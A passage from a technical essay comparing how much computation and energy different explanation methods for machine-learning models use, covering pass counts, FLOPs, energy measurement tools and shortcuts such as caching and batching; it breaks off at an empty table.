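The table below shows how many TFLOPs (trillions of FLOPs) several explainers need for the review, using the parameter settings from the pass counts. One column assumes that the program computes only the gradients it needs, and counts an input-only backward pass as about one forward pass. The other assumes that the program also computes the weight gradients and discards them.

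| Method | Passes | TFLOPs, input gradients only | TFLOPs, weight gradients as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching | 3 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 40 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Activation patching | 146 | 14 | 14 |
| KernelSHAP | 1,002 | 97 | 97 |
| Shapley value sampling | 10,240 | 990 | 990 |

Without the rounding, Integrated Gradients takes 4.1 TFLOPs instead of 3.9. Once trained, an amortised explainer the size of BERT-base would take 0.097 TFLOPs per review.

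Shapley sampling takes 256 times as many passes as Integrated Gradients. It also takes about 256 times as many FLOPs if the program computes only input gradients, or 171 times as many if it computes weight gradients too. The choice between passes and FLOPs hardly matters when two explainers differ this much.

It can matter when the pass counts are close. Suppose the developer divides the review into 50 phrases and hides one at a time. This takes 51 forward passes, more than the 40 passes of Integrated Gradients, but it uses 4.9 TFLOPs, fewer than the 5.8 that Integrated Gradients uses with weight gradients. If the developer switches off the weight gradients, Integrated Gradients takes both fewer passes and fewer FLOPs.

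The comparison between explaining a model and training it also changes. Half of the 2 million passes in training are full backward passes, which cost twice as much as a forward pass. In forward-equivalents, the operations of one forward pass, each of the 100,000 examples costs three in each of the 10 epochs:

$$100{,}000 \times 10 \times 3 = 3{,}000{,}000$$

Integrated Gradients still takes about 40 forward-equivalents per explanation when it computes only input gradients, so its total now matches that of training after 75,000 explanations instead of 50,000. The total for Shapley sampling exceeds that of training on the 293rd explanation instead of the 196th. If the training total also includes one prediction per explanation, Integrated Gradients exceeds it on the 76,924th explanation and Shapley sampling still exceeds it on the 293rd.

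The tipping point for Integrated Gradients depends on the implementation. If a backward pass takes 1.1 forward-equivalents, the method's total computation exceeds that of training on the 71,429th explanation. If the implementation also computes weight gradients, each explanation takes 60 forward-equivalents and the tipping point returns to 50,000, because a backward pass then takes as much computation in explaining as in training.

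All these figures assume that the training texts are as long as the text being explained. If the developer trained on 128-token reviews and now explains 512-token reviews, training took less than a quarter of the computation it would have taken at 512 tokens. Integrated Gradients then uses as much computation after about 17,300 explanations, although the number of passes is the same as when the lengths match.

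### Work that pass counts leave out

Many explainers do so little arithmetic outside the model that counting passes captures nearly all of their computation. After its 1,002 passes, KernelSHAP fits a linear model with 512 coefficients to 1,000 outputs. By ordinary least squares, that takes roughly 0.6 GFLOPs, less than a hundredth of a single forward pass. *Prospector Heads* (Machiraju, Derry and colleagues, 2024) attaches an attribution module to a model's token embeddings that probably also does little arithmetic. The module assigns each embedding to one of a set of learned concepts and looks up scores for the concepts and their combinations, with no backward pass and only hundreds of trained parameters.

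Other methods run several networks of different sizes, so adding up their passes makes little sense. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) breaks a network's weights into components. Each training step includes a forward pass through the original network, a forward and a backward pass through a second network that estimates the importance of the components, and forward and backward passes through the decomposed model for each of three losses on two batches of data. The paper converts all these passes to FLOPs before adding them up.

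TreeSHAP makes no model passes, at least under the definition used for pass counts. Scott Lundberg and colleagues designed it to compute exact Shapley values for ensembles of decision trees, which companies often use for tabular data such as loan applications. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features and ends at a leaf with a number, and the prediction is the sum of those numbers. With 30 features, an exact black-box calculation would run the ensemble more than a billion times.

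TreeSHAP instead reads the trees themselves. It walks down all the branches of a tree once and keeps track of what share of the feature sets of each size would reach each node. At a leaf, it uses these shares to credit every feature on the path from the root. A path contains at most $D$ features, where $D$ is the depth of the tree, and working out the credit for one of them takes a number of steps proportional to $D$. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves each, the running time is

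$$O(T L D^2)$$

With 1,000 trees of depth 6 and 64 leaves, the product is about 2.3 million, compared with about 6,000 comparisons for one prediction. An explanation therefore costs on the order of several hundred predictions, although the notation hides constant factors and the true ratio depends on the code. A pass count would put the cost at zero. (A strict FLOP count has a gap here as well, since comparisons are neither additions nor multiplications. For trees, it is better to count every elementary step.)

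The clearest example comes from training-data attribution, which scores training examples by their influence on an output. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, calculate the FLOPs for TRAK, one such method. For every training example, TRAK computes the gradient with respect to all $P$ weights of the model. Storing and comparing the full gradients would be impractical, so TRAK projects each one to $k$ numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix. It then uses the projected gradients to compute the scores.

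Because TRAK needs the weight gradients, each training example of $t$ tokens takes a forward pass and a full backward pass, or $6Pt$ FLOPs by the simple rule without attention. Multiplying the gradient by the random matrix takes $k(2P - 1)$, or about $2kP$. The projection costs more than the gradient when

$$2kP > 6Pt, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad k > 3t$$

The number of weights cancels out, so the threshold is the same for small and large models. It is 1,536 for examples of 512 tokens and 6,144 for the 2,048-token texts that Khaddaj and colleagues use. They project to 15,360 numbers, so their projections take 2.5 times as many FLOPs as the gradients. The remaining algebra adds less than 0.1%.

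They estimate that attributing 80 million examples with a language model of 125 million parameters takes $4.3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, about 210 times as many as training that model took. Much of the difference arises because training used only 1.33 million of the 80 million examples. But the gradients account for only $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, and nearly all the rest is projection. A count of passes would include the 80 million forward and 80 million backward passes but leave out about 70% of the arithmetic.

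The derivation assumes an ordinary matrix multiplication, and a random matrix with a special structure could make the projection require fewer FLOPs. A smaller $k$ could also reduce the count, perhaps with some loss of accuracy. At $k = 1{,}024$, the projection would take a sixth as many FLOPs as the gradients, while the number of passes would stay the same.

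## The case for measuring energy

A processor uses energy for arithmetic, but also when it fetches weights and activations from memory, writes results back, and waits for data. Counts of passes and FLOPs leave out these other uses, while a measurement in joules includes them for all the hardware inside the measurement boundary. Pan and Mishra (2023), in *Hardware Acceleration of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found that a GPU can use more energy than a CPU on some very small explanation tasks. They attribute this to memory access and to threads that delay one another, rather than to the calculations.

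Energy is also the unit closest to the practical consequences. The owner of a computer pays for electricity by the kilowatt-hour (kWh), which is 3.6 million joules. A battery stores a fixed amount of energy, and generating electricity usually causes emissions. *Double-Exponential Increases in Inference Energy* (2024) cites Google's report that machine learning accounted for 10% to 15% of the company's energy use between 2019 and 2021. Inference, the use of models after training, took 60% of that, and every explanation of a deployed model adds to it. (Energy is a less direct measure for people who rent a GPU, because they usually pay by the hour however much power it draws.)

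A measurement on a different model gives a rough idea of the energy needed for the film review. *Harnessing MPI mutations for AI error detection* (2026) reports about 0.0073 watt-hours per 1,000 tokens for AST-T5, a language model for program code. That is 26 joules per 1,000 tokens, or 13.5 for 512. The table below uses an assumed 13.5 joules for every pass through BERT-base and compares the totals with a 60-watt-hour laptop battery.

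| Method | Passes | Energy (joules) | Share of the battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised explainer, once trained | 1 | 13.5 | 0.006% |
| Integrated Gradients | 40 | 540 | 0.25% |
| KernelSHAP | 1,002 | 13,500 | 6% |
| Shapley value sampling | 10,240 | 138,000 | 64% |

The table's figures are pass counts multiplied by a constant, so the ratios between the explainers are the same as in passes. The developer has to measure energy use to find out whether those ratios hold in joules.

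### From power readings to joules per explanation

Instruments record the power of a piece of hardware, not of an explanation. The developer therefore runs the explainer $N$ times in a row, which takes $T$ seconds, and reads the power at intervals of $\Delta t$ seconds. Multiplying each reading $P_k$ by the interval and adding up the products gives the energy of the whole run. The developer can then subtract what the machine would have used while idle and divide by the number of explanations:

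$$E_{\text{explanation}} = \frac{1}{N} \left( \sum_k P_k\, \Delta t - P_{\text{idle}}\, T \right)$$

$N$ has to be large because the readings can be far apart. CodeCarbon, a widely used Python library for tracking energy, takes a reading every 15 seconds by default, according to *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025). If Integrated Gradients explains the review in 0.2 seconds, a single explanation will almost always fall between two readings. A thousand explanations take 200 seconds and span about 13 readings. *Towards Sustainable NLP* (2025) uses the same approach for ordinary inference, measuring the total energy for 1,024 texts and dividing by 1,024 to get the energy per text.

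Whether to subtract idle power is a real choice, and it can change which explainer looks cheaper. Suppose the developer's computer draws 100 watts when idle. Integrated Gradients processes its 20 steps as one batch, which keeps the GPU busy. The alternative is to hide each of the review's 50 phrases in turn and run the texts one at a time, which takes longer but draws less power. The figures are invented:

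| | Integrated Gradients | Hiding phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Time per explanation | 0.2 s | 0.5 s |
| Power while running | 400 W | 200 W |
| Energy, idle power included | 80 J | 100 J |
| Energy, idle power subtracted | 60 J | 50 J |

If the computer stays on all day anyway, the explanations add only the energy above idle, and hiding phrases uses less energy than Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients uses less if the developer switches the computer on just to produce explanations, because the idle energy then counts too. Readers can calculate both figures if a paper reports the running time and the idle power along with the joules.

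The measurement also needs repeating, since other programs and chip temperature affect the power draw. Like a pass count, an energy figure has to be reported with the explainer's settings. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) runs Integrated Gradients with 50 steps and a smoothed version with 50 noisy copies of the input. With 50 steps for each copy, the smoothed version computes 2,500 gradients per explanation, so an energy figure for "Integrated Gradients" could differ about fiftyfold depending on which version is measured.

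### Meters, counters and estimates

A plug-in energy meter, placed between the computer and the wall socket, measures all the electricity the computer draws, including power supply losses and the fans. It cannot separate the explainer's use from that of other programs. Basic meters cost less than ten euros and usually have no data connection, so someone has to read the display.

Software can read energy use or power draw from the chips themselves. Intel processors have energy counters known as RAPL (running average power limit), which cover the CPU and, on many machines, the memory. Reading them often requires administrator rights, which users of a shared server may not have. NVIDIA's management library, NVML, gives the power draw of the company's GPUs, and the command-line tool nvidia-smi prints the same readings.

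CodeCarbon adds the CPU and GPU readings to an estimate for memory, which it bases on how much memory the computer has. Carbontracker, a similar package, adds up only the readings. According to a tutorial from the French research project InExtenso (2024), when there are no readings, such tools can multiply the chip's thermal design power (TDP), a rating from the manufacturer, by a usage factor.

| Instrument | Where the figure comes from | What it covers |
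|---|---|---|
| Plug-in meter | Current through the socket | The whole computer |
| RAPL | Counters in the CPU | CPU, often memory |
| NVML | Sensors on the GPU | GPU |
| Carbontracker | RAPL and NVML | CPU and GPU |
| CodeCarbon | RAPL and NVML, plus an estimate | CPU, GPU and memory |
| Static estimate | Rated power times running time | Usually one processor |

Agreement between software tools is weak evidence that they are right, because many of them use the same sensors. *The Cost of Understanding* (Jean-Quartier, Bein and colleagues, 2023) compares eleven tools for assessing the cost of computation, at least three of which (Powerstat, Perf and Likwid) read the RAPL counters. If RAPL misses some of the power, all three will miss it.

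### Testing CodeCarbon against a meter

An independent check has to come from outside the computer. For *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, Fischer (2025) plugged a workstation with an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA RTX 4090 GPU into a basic meter and pointed a camera at the meter's display. Software read the digits at the start and end of each run. He compared the meter readings with CodeCarbon's estimates and with a static estimate that assumed a constant 300 watts for the GPU or 125 watts for the CPU.

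The test covered 30 image classifiers and 20 language models, ranging from about 2 million to 23 billion parameters. Each image classifier ran for 2 minutes and each language model for 15, and Fischer averaged the results over three runs. CodeCarbon tracked the differences between models fairly well, but its estimates were always 20% to 30% too low. The static estimate ranged from 40% too low to 40% too high. It overestimated the energy use of small models, which leave much of the GPU unused, and underestimated that of large ones. The largest draw at the socket was 534 watts, almost twice the assumed 300.

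A steady underestimate has little effect when a developer compares two explainers on one machine. If CodeCarbon's reading is 20% too low for one and 30% too low for the other, the ratio of their measured energies is off by a factor of 0.8/0.7, or about 14%. That error could matter for the two explainers in the invented example, whose energies differ by 20% to 25%, but it would not matter for Shapley sampling and Integrated Gradients, which differ by a factor of 256 in passes.

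Comparing a CPU run with a GPU run is riskier, because CodeCarbon's error for nearly all the classifiers was more than ten times as large on the CPU. With the image classifier EfficientNetV2s, the error for 1,000 images was 5,225 joules on the CPU and 12 joules on the GPU. These are absolute errors, so part of the gap is probably due to the slow CPU run using more energy in total.

Fischer tested only ordinary inference on one workstation, so the size of the error on other machines, or for backward passes, is uncertain. His method also isn't easy to use in a data centre, where he suggests power distribution units that meter each outlet.

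### From the chip to the power station

An energy estimate depends on how much of the data centre it includes. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which examines how language models represent cause and effect internally, estimates that its experiments took 120 GPU-hours at 0.4 kWh each, or 48 kWh. It then multiplies by a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.5 to include the rest of the data centre, for a total of 72 kWh. PUE is the electricity a data centre uses divided by the electricity its computers use, so it accounts for cooling and for losses in power distribution.

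InExtenso considers PUE incomplete. Its tutorial cites a ratio of about 1.83 between the total energy used by Jean Zay, a French supercomputer, and the energy that computing jobs added while running. Applying that ratio to the 48 kWh would give 88 kWh. *Towards Sustainable NLP* leaves PUE at 1.0 and acknowledges that the actual energy use was higher. The same energy use at the chip can therefore be reported as 48, 72 or 88 kWh.

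Converting energy to carbon adds one more factor, the emissions per kilowatt-hour of the local electricity supply. *Causal Tongue-Tie* uses 581 grams of CO₂-equivalent per kilowatt-hour, which turns its 72 kWh into about 42 kilograms. With the 380 grams that Fischer uses for Germany, the same experiments, run on the same hardware and using the same energy, would have caused 27 kilograms.

The carbon factor cancels out when two explainers run in the same place at the same time. Otherwise it can reverse their ranking. An explainer that uses 100 joules causes about 11 milligrams of emissions at the German rate, while one that uses 80 joules causes about 13 milligrams at a higher rate. Joules are therefore more informative for choosing an explainer, though someone choosing where to run a data centre needs the emissions in grams.

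### Energy measurements of explainers

The evidence on explainers themselves is thin. Most of the available figures cover something other than a single explanation, or come from simulation.

*Evaluating SHAP-based explanations for defect predictions In software engineering* (Saud, 2025), a master's thesis, comes closest to a direct measurement. Saud trained a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, to predict which parts of a program contain defects, and tracked energy use with CodeCarbon. Generating explanations with SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values, added 0.220 kWh, an increase of 40.7% over the baseline.

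That is 792,000 joules (0.22 kWh) in total, or 792 joules per explanation if there were 1,000 explanations and 79 if there were 10,000. The percentage is harder to interpret because the baseline, which it implies was about 0.54 kWh, probably included work other than one prediction per explanation. Otherwise the percentage would have been much higher, since even TreeSHAP takes as much computation as several hundred predictions. If CodeCarbon's reading was 20% to 30% too low, as in Fischer's GPU tests, the explanations took between 0.28 and 0.31 kWh. Random forests usually run on CPUs, though, so the error may well have been larger.

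Jean-Quartier and colleagues also used CodeCarbon, but to measure the energy used in developing models. They built a cancer classifier, a regression model for the energy use of buildings and an image detector, and ran them on three machines. They combined each model with either SHAP or feature reduction, which discards the less useful inputs. Feature reduction raised the cancer classifier's score from 78.4% to 79.3% and left the accuracy of the other models unchanged. The energy measurements cover whole development runs, so they are of little help in estimating how much energy a developer would save by switching from one explainer to another.

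A reviewer of *The Cost of Understanding* notes that results also differed significantly between the test systems. The installation instructions in *XAI for Sustainable ML*, the code that accompanies the study, include a CPU-only version of PyTorch, so at least some of the runs probably used CPUs, where CodeCarbon's errors were largest in Fischer's tests.

Pan and Mishra compared hardware rather than explainers. They rewrote Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and model distillation (fitting a simple model that imitates the original) as matrix operations and ran them on a CPU, a GPU and a TPU, Google's chip for neural networks. They report performance per watt, which amounts to explanations per joule, as a ratio to another processor's. The figures below are for model distillation.

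| TPU's advantage in performance per watt | Host CPU included | Host CPU excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Over the CPU, geometric mean | 16 | 39 |
| Over the CPU, weighted mean | 33 | 69 |
| Over the GPU, geometric mean | 8.4 | 18.6 |
| Over the GPU, weighted mean | 13.8 | 31 |

A TPU needs a host CPU to feed it data, so the figures that include the host's power are more relevant to an operator who has to power the whole machine. Leaving out the host's power more than doubles the TPU's advantage in every row, and the choice of average makes almost as much difference. If an explanation took 1,000 joules on the CPU, it would take 63 joules on the TPU by the lowest of the four CPU comparisons above and 14 by the highest. The abstract gives only the highest ratio, 69. Pan and Mishra do not name the instrument they used to measure power, so nobody can apply Fischer's error ranges to their results.

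Their running times show why energy ratios don't carry over from one machine to another. On the image classifier VGG19, Shapley values took 1.3 times as long as Integrated Gradients on the CPU but 4.5 times as long on the GPU. The energy ratio changed too, unless differences in power compensated. Schwarzenberg and colleagues preferred passes partly because of this dependence on hardware. But for someone who already owns the machine, the dependence is a reason to measure energy on it, because that machine's ratio determines the electricity bill.

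Siddique, Khalil and Hoque (2025), in *ApproXAI*, describe an improvement that would show up only in a measurement of energy. They applied approximate multiplication, which needs simpler circuits than exact multiplication, to the same three explanation methods. The number of passes and the number of multiplications stay the same. Running time hardly changed either. Integrated Gradients on a TPU took 4.77 seconds per ten inputs with approximate multiplication and 4.70 without. Power fell by nearly half, so energy per explanation would also fall by nearly half.

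Siddique and colleagues estimated the halving rather than measuring it with a power meter. For the TPU, they described the circuits in a hardware design language and simulated their power use gate by gate. For the GPU, they extrapolated from the power of the approximate multiplier. Their efficiency figures are hard to reconcile with the claimed saving. If power halves at the same speed, performance per watt should double, but the TPU's reported advantage over the CPU drops from a factor of 15 to 7.4 with approximate multiplication. Even if both processors used the approximate version, the advantage should have stayed at about 15. The saving is plausible, since simpler circuits do use less power, but its size is unconfirmed. The approximation also affected the explanations, and one setting suppressed important features of the test image.

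The energy figures in Corona, Rodrigues and colleagues (2024), *From Black Box to Transparency*, probably come from simulation too. The paper compares the consistency and cost of explainers, and its code contains an energy simulator and a CPU usage monitor. Such a simulator can rank explainers by how long they occupy the processor, but it can't capture differences in power that its assumptions leave out.

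More direct measurements would not be difficult. *XAI Efficiency Benchmark* (Alimzade, 2025) offers a free toolkit that runs several explainers on a choice of models and records running time, memory and energy. It seems aimed mainly at image models.

### Explanations on small devices

On a phone or a factory sensor, energy can decide whether an explainer is usable at all, because the battery and the device's ability to shed heat set hard limits. The developer may also be able to send the work to a server. *Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems* (2026) has a cost function for this decision, which defines the cost of an explanation method $m$ on device $d$ as energy but calculates it from two times:

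$$\text{cost}(m, d) = \alpha\, T_{\text{compute}} + \beta\, T_{\text{comm}}$$

$T_{\text{compute}}$ is the time spent computing the explanation, and $T_{\text{comm}}$ is the time spent sending data. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ reflect the priorities of the application, such as speed or power consumption. The result is in joules only if $\alpha$ is the power drawn while computing and $\beta$ the power drawn while communicating.

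A hypothetical sensor draws 5 watts while computing and 2 watts while transmitting. It can compute an explanation itself in 4 seconds, using 20 joules. It can also spend one second and 2 joules sending the data to a server, which computes the explanation in half a second at 300 watts, using 150 joules. Using the server saves the sensor 90% of its energy but raises the total from 20 joules to 152. With $\alpha$ fixed at the sensor's 5 watts, the formula gives 4.5 joules for the server option, which is neither the sensor's energy use nor the total. The computing weight $\alpha$ therefore has to change with the device that does the computing, and the developer has to decide whether to count the server's energy.

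Small devices also need different instruments. *On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance* (2026), which applies explainable models to equipment in a dairy plant, measured energy on a laptop with PyJoules, a Python library. PyJoules could not read the counters on the Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer, so the study used the board's own power monitor instead. The results cover complete runs, including data loading, training and evaluation, so, like those of Jean-Quartier and colleagues, they can't be broken down into joules per explanation.

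### Language models

Papers on explaining language models often report computation in units other than energy. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) reports about 440 model calls to explain one loan decision, based on four permutations with 22 evaluations each and five reference inputs per evaluation. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) uses KernelSHAP to find out how adjectives in a prompt affect five language models, and reports about 1,425,000 calls for the whole study.

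Figures from *Causal Tongue-Tie* allow a rough conversion to joules. It reports that a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 0.4 seconds to generate a short answer, and it estimates 0.4 kWh per GPU-hour, or an average of 400 watts. One answer therefore uses about 160 joules. At that rate, 440 calls would use about 70,000 joules, a third of the 60-watt-hour laptop battery, and 1,425,000 calls would use 63 kWh. Calls that only classify a text or run in large batches would probably use much less.

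*Rule of Thumb* (2026) reports only running times, even in its section on environmental impacts. Using SHAP to explain one prediction of a language model for court cases took an average of 1,320 seconds without a GPU. If the CPU drew the 125 watts that Fischer assumed for his static estimate, the average explanation used 165,000 joules, or about 46 watt-hours. This is also a static estimate, and static estimates for CPU-only runs had some of the largest errors in Fischer's tests.

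## Does every model pass cost the same?

The energy table for the film review multiplied each pass count by 13.5 joules. This is accurate only if every pass uses the same amount of energy, which is nearly true for some pairs of explainers and far from true for others.

Passes through a language model can take very different amounts of computation because inputs vary so much in length. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) study how to find which passages of a text a language model relied on to answer a question. Testing each passage by removing it takes one model pass per passage. That is about 41 passes for a question in the HotpotQA data set, where the passages are sentences from Wikipedia, and about 38 for one in QASPER, where they are paragraphs of a research paper. But the QASPER texts average 4,116 tokens and the HotpotQA texts 1,249, so the 38 passes take roughly three times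 as many operations as the 41.

Input length can also affect the number of operations needed to explain the film review. In Shapley sampling, every input stays at 512 tokens if the developer replaces hidden words with padding. If the developer deleted the hidden words instead, the inputs would average about 256 tokens. The explanation would still take 10,240 passes but, by the formula for BERT-base, slightly less than half as many operations.

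### The cost of leaving out each passage

AttriBoT is a set of shortcuts for computing leave-one-out scores. For a question $Q$, a response $R$ and a context $C$, the score of passage $s_i$ is the drop in the log-probability of the response when the passage is missing:

$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

If removing a passage halves the probability of the response, the passage's score is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Because the response already exists, the model can compute its new probability in one forward pass over the remaining text and the response, without generating any new text.

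Let $|C|$ be the number of passages, each $T$ tokens long, and $P$ the number of parameters. A forward pass takes about $2P$ FLOPs per token. With one passage missing, $T(|C| - 1)$ tokens remain, and the program has to do this once for each of the $|C|$ passages:

$$|C| \times 2P \times T(|C| - 1) = 2PT|C|(|C| - 1)$$

Liu and colleagues leave out the question and the response, which are usually short compared with the context. They also assume that the program saved the probability for the full context while the model was generating the response.

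For 40 sentences of 30 tokens and a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula gives about 6,550 TFLOPs. With 80 sentences of the same length, the number of passes doubles and each pass processes about twice as much text, so the number of operations roughly quadruples.

### Reusing earlier computation

Much of this work repeats earlier computation. In a language model that reads from left to right, the keys and values for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Removing the 30th sentence therefore leaves the keys and values of the first 29 unchanged. The program can store them during the run on the full context, reuse them, and compute only what follows the removed sentence.

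When passage $i$ is missing, $|C| - i$ passages come after it. Adding these up gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{|C|} 2PT(|C| - i) = PT|C|(|C| - 1)$$

which is exactly half the original cost. The number of passes is still $|C|$, but they are now very unequal. With 40 sentences, removing the first means processing the other 39 again, while removing the last means processing only the text after the context.

Caching does not change the scores, apart from small rounding errors. Liu and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 1.6 instead of 2. They don't explain the difference, but one likely reason is that a short pass still has to read all the model's weights from memory, so it takes more time per token than a long one.

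How much caching saves depends on which passages an explainer removes. ContextCite, an earlier method, removes random sets of passages and fits a linear model to the results, much as LIME does. If it keeps each of the 40 sentences with probability one half, a pass without caching processes 20 sentences on average, compared with 39 for leave-one-out. With caching, a pass can reuse only the sentences before the first removed one. For ContextCite that is about one sentence on average, which leaves 19 to process, while leave-one-out averages 19.5. A ContextCite pass therefore takes about half as many operations as a leave-one-out pass without caching and almost the same number with it.

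The developer cannot use this shortcut when removing words in BERT-base, because every token attends to every other. Changing the last word of the review changes the keys and values of all the other tokens from the second layer on. Activation patching does allow some reuse, because patching a head does not affect the layers before it, so a program that has stored their activations can start from the patched layer. Based on the operation counts for each step of a layer, the 144 patched runs then take as much computation as about 74 complete forward passes.

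The saving is larger when the change comes near the output. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) look for the internal features that support an image classifier's prediction by switching off channels one at a time. For ResNet50, they set each channel to zero just before the final layer, so only that layer has to run again. The first round alone has 2,048 channels to try, and counting each trial as a full forward pass would greatly overstate the computation.

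### Grouping passages and using a smaller model

AttriBoT's other shortcuts give up some accuracy. One scores whole paragraphs before it scores sentences. If each paragraph has $H$ sentences, the program makes $|C|/H$ passes with one paragraph missing. It then keeps the fraction $\beta$ of paragraphs with the highest scores, throws the rest away, and tests the remaining sentences one at a time. The total is

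$$2PT|C|\left(\left(\beta^2 + \frac{1}{H}\right)|C| - \beta - 1\right)$$

Suppose the 40 sentences form ten paragraphs of four, and the program keeps two paragraphs. It makes ten passes over 36 sentences and eight passes over seven sentences. That is 18 passes instead of 40, a reduction by a factor of 2.2. The operations fall by a factor of 3.75, because eight of the passes are very short.

A smaller model can also stand in for the large one. The small model calculates how probable the large model's response is with each passage missing. If it has $P'$ parameters, the operations fall by a factor of $P/P'$, while the number of passes is unchanged. A variant uses the small model only for screening. It keeps the fraction $\alpha$ of passages with the highest scores, and the large model then scores those again in a shortened context:

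$$2P'T|C|(|C| - 1) + 2PT\alpha|C|(\alpha|C| - 1)$$

If ten of 40 sentences are kept, this takes 40 passes of the small model and ten of the large one. The number of passes rises from 40 to 50, but the number of floating-point operations falls by a factor of almost 6 when the small model has 8 billion parameters.

The table applies the formulas to the same 40 sentences, with 70 billion parameters in the large model.

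| Method | Passes | TFLOPs | Reduction in passes | Reduction in FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact leave-one-out | 40 | 6,550 | 1 | 1 |
| Caching | 40 | 3,280 | 1 | 2 |
| Grouping, two paragraphs kept | 18 | 1,750 | 2.2 | 3.75 |
| 8-billion-parameter model instead | 40 | 750 | 1 | 8.75 |
| Screening with that model, ten sentences kept | 50 | 1,130 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| Caching, grouping and a 1-billion-parameter model | 18 | 12 | 2.2 | 525 |

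(The formulas leave out the runs with nothing removed, which a new model or a shortened text makes necessary. In the last row, they would add two passes and lower the reduction in FLOPs to about 430.)

A pass count doesn't show the benefit of caching or of the smaller model, and it shows only part of the benefit of grouping. It also makes screening look worse than not screening. The developer would need either FLOPs or a separate pass count for each model to see that screening saves computation.

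Liu and colleagues tested these approximations with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and smaller Llama models. On HotpotQA, a paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores, which supports grouping. The large model's sentence scores had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 with those from the 1-billion-parameter model. When the 8-billion-parameter model kept its ten highest-scoring sentences, they included 85% of those that stood out in the large model's scores, but screening removed the other 15% before the large model could score them. Small models from a different family worked somewhat less well.

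Together, the shortcuts gave a measured speed-up of more than 300 times. At that speed, mean average precision against human annotations of the important HotpotQA sentences was 10% lower than for exact leave-one-out. Mean average precision is high when the important sentences rank near the top. Agreement with the large model's own scores fell further. That loss matters to someone who wants to know what the large model relied on, since a sentence that people consider important may have had little effect on the model.

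### Batching

Two passes with the same arithmetic can take different amounts of time. A GPU can carry out thousands of operations at once, but a single short input often leaves much of it idle. Processing 50 inputs together keeps more of the GPU busy and lets it read the model's weights once for the whole batch instead of 50 times.

Batching requires all the inputs to be available in advance. Integrated Gradients meets that condition because the 20 blends of baseline and input depend only on the two endpoints. Shapley sampling meets it too, since the program can draw all its permutations before running the model. A method that uses each result to choose its next input must run those passes one after another.

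Suppose a model takes $4 + b$ milliseconds to process a batch of $b$ reviews, so one review takes 5 milliseconds and 50 take 54. One explainer hides 500 random sets of words. Another adjusts a single set 500 times, using each output to decide on the next adjustment. Both make 500 forward passes per review, and the GPU can process up to 50 inputs at a time.

| | Random sets | Successive adjustments |
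|---|---|---|
| Passes per review | 500 | 500 |
| Time for one review on its own | 0.54 s | 2.5 s |
| Time for 50 reviews | 27 s | 27 s |
| Wait for the first of the 50 | 0.54 s | 27 s |

With 50 reviews to explain, the second explainer can fill the GPU by processing them all in parallel. It then matches the first explainer's throughput of about 1.9 explanations per second, but returns no results until the end. With only one review, it takes nearly five times as long as the first. The pass count therefore predicts the explainers' relative throughput on the batch but not their relative latency.

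Memory limits the size of a batch. Methods that use only forward passes can usually fit more inputs in a batch, because a backward pass needs the stored activations of every input.

This distinction matters in a comparison by Zhang and McMillan, who timed three methods for explaining the image classifier VGG16 on 100 images with an RTX 3090 GPU. Each method ran with the largest batch that its code and the GPU's memory allowed. They started timing after a warm-up image and excluded the time taken to load the model and data. GPU work runs in the background while the main program continues, so the program waited for the GPU to finish before reading the clock.

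The paper's own method, FEI, took 1.58 seconds per image. RISE, which averages over random masks, took 6.34 seconds. Extremal Perturbation, which like FEI searches for masks that preserve the prediction, took 33.5 seconds.

FEI searches for a nested series of masks, each of which keeps a set share of the image and as much of the model's confidence as possible. It runs 100 optimisation steps for each of five mask sizes. Each step is a forward and a backward pass that starts from the mask the previous step produced, and each mask size builds on the one before. The 500 steps for an image must therefore run in order, so FEI can only fill a large batch by processing several images together. RISE, by contrast, can fill a batch with masks for a single image.

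The figures are therefore averages for a busy machine, and Zhang and McMillan call them throughput rather than latency. A person waiting for one explanation might see a different ranking. At 1.58 seconds per image, an FEI step takes about 3 milliseconds of GPU time. If a step on one image alone took more than about 13 milliseconds, FEI would need more than 6.34 seconds, and RISE would be faster if it kept its speed on a single image. It is uncertain whether a step takes that long, because VGG16 is a fairly large network and may keep much of the GPU busy even with one image.

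AttriBoT's speed-up of more than 300 times also depends on whether it is measured in machine time or waiting time. Liu and colleagues measured GPU-seconds, so four GPUs working for one second count as four GPU-seconds. They spread models with more than 15 billion parameters across several GPUs and ran smaller ones on a single GPU. If the 70-billion-parameter model used all four GPUs in a server and the faster method used one, a 300-fold saving in GPU-seconds would shorten the wait by a factor of 75. For someone who pays for GPU time, the 300-fold figure is more relevant.

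### Measurements that agree with the pass count

Pass counts can also predict running time very well. In *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026) explain a small neural network that recognises faults in the electricity supply, such as a brief drop in voltage, from a signal of 640 voltage measurements. Their explainer masks 64 consecutive measurements at a time, moving the mask in steps of eight, and records how the output changes. The mask has 73 positions, so one explanation takes 74 forward passes, including one on the unaltered signal.

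Repeating the explanation with 100 versions of the network tests how far the explanation can be trusted. The versions have the same architecture but slightly different weights, all plausible given the training data. The repetitions bring the total to 7,400 passes.

| | CPU | GPU |
|---|---|---|
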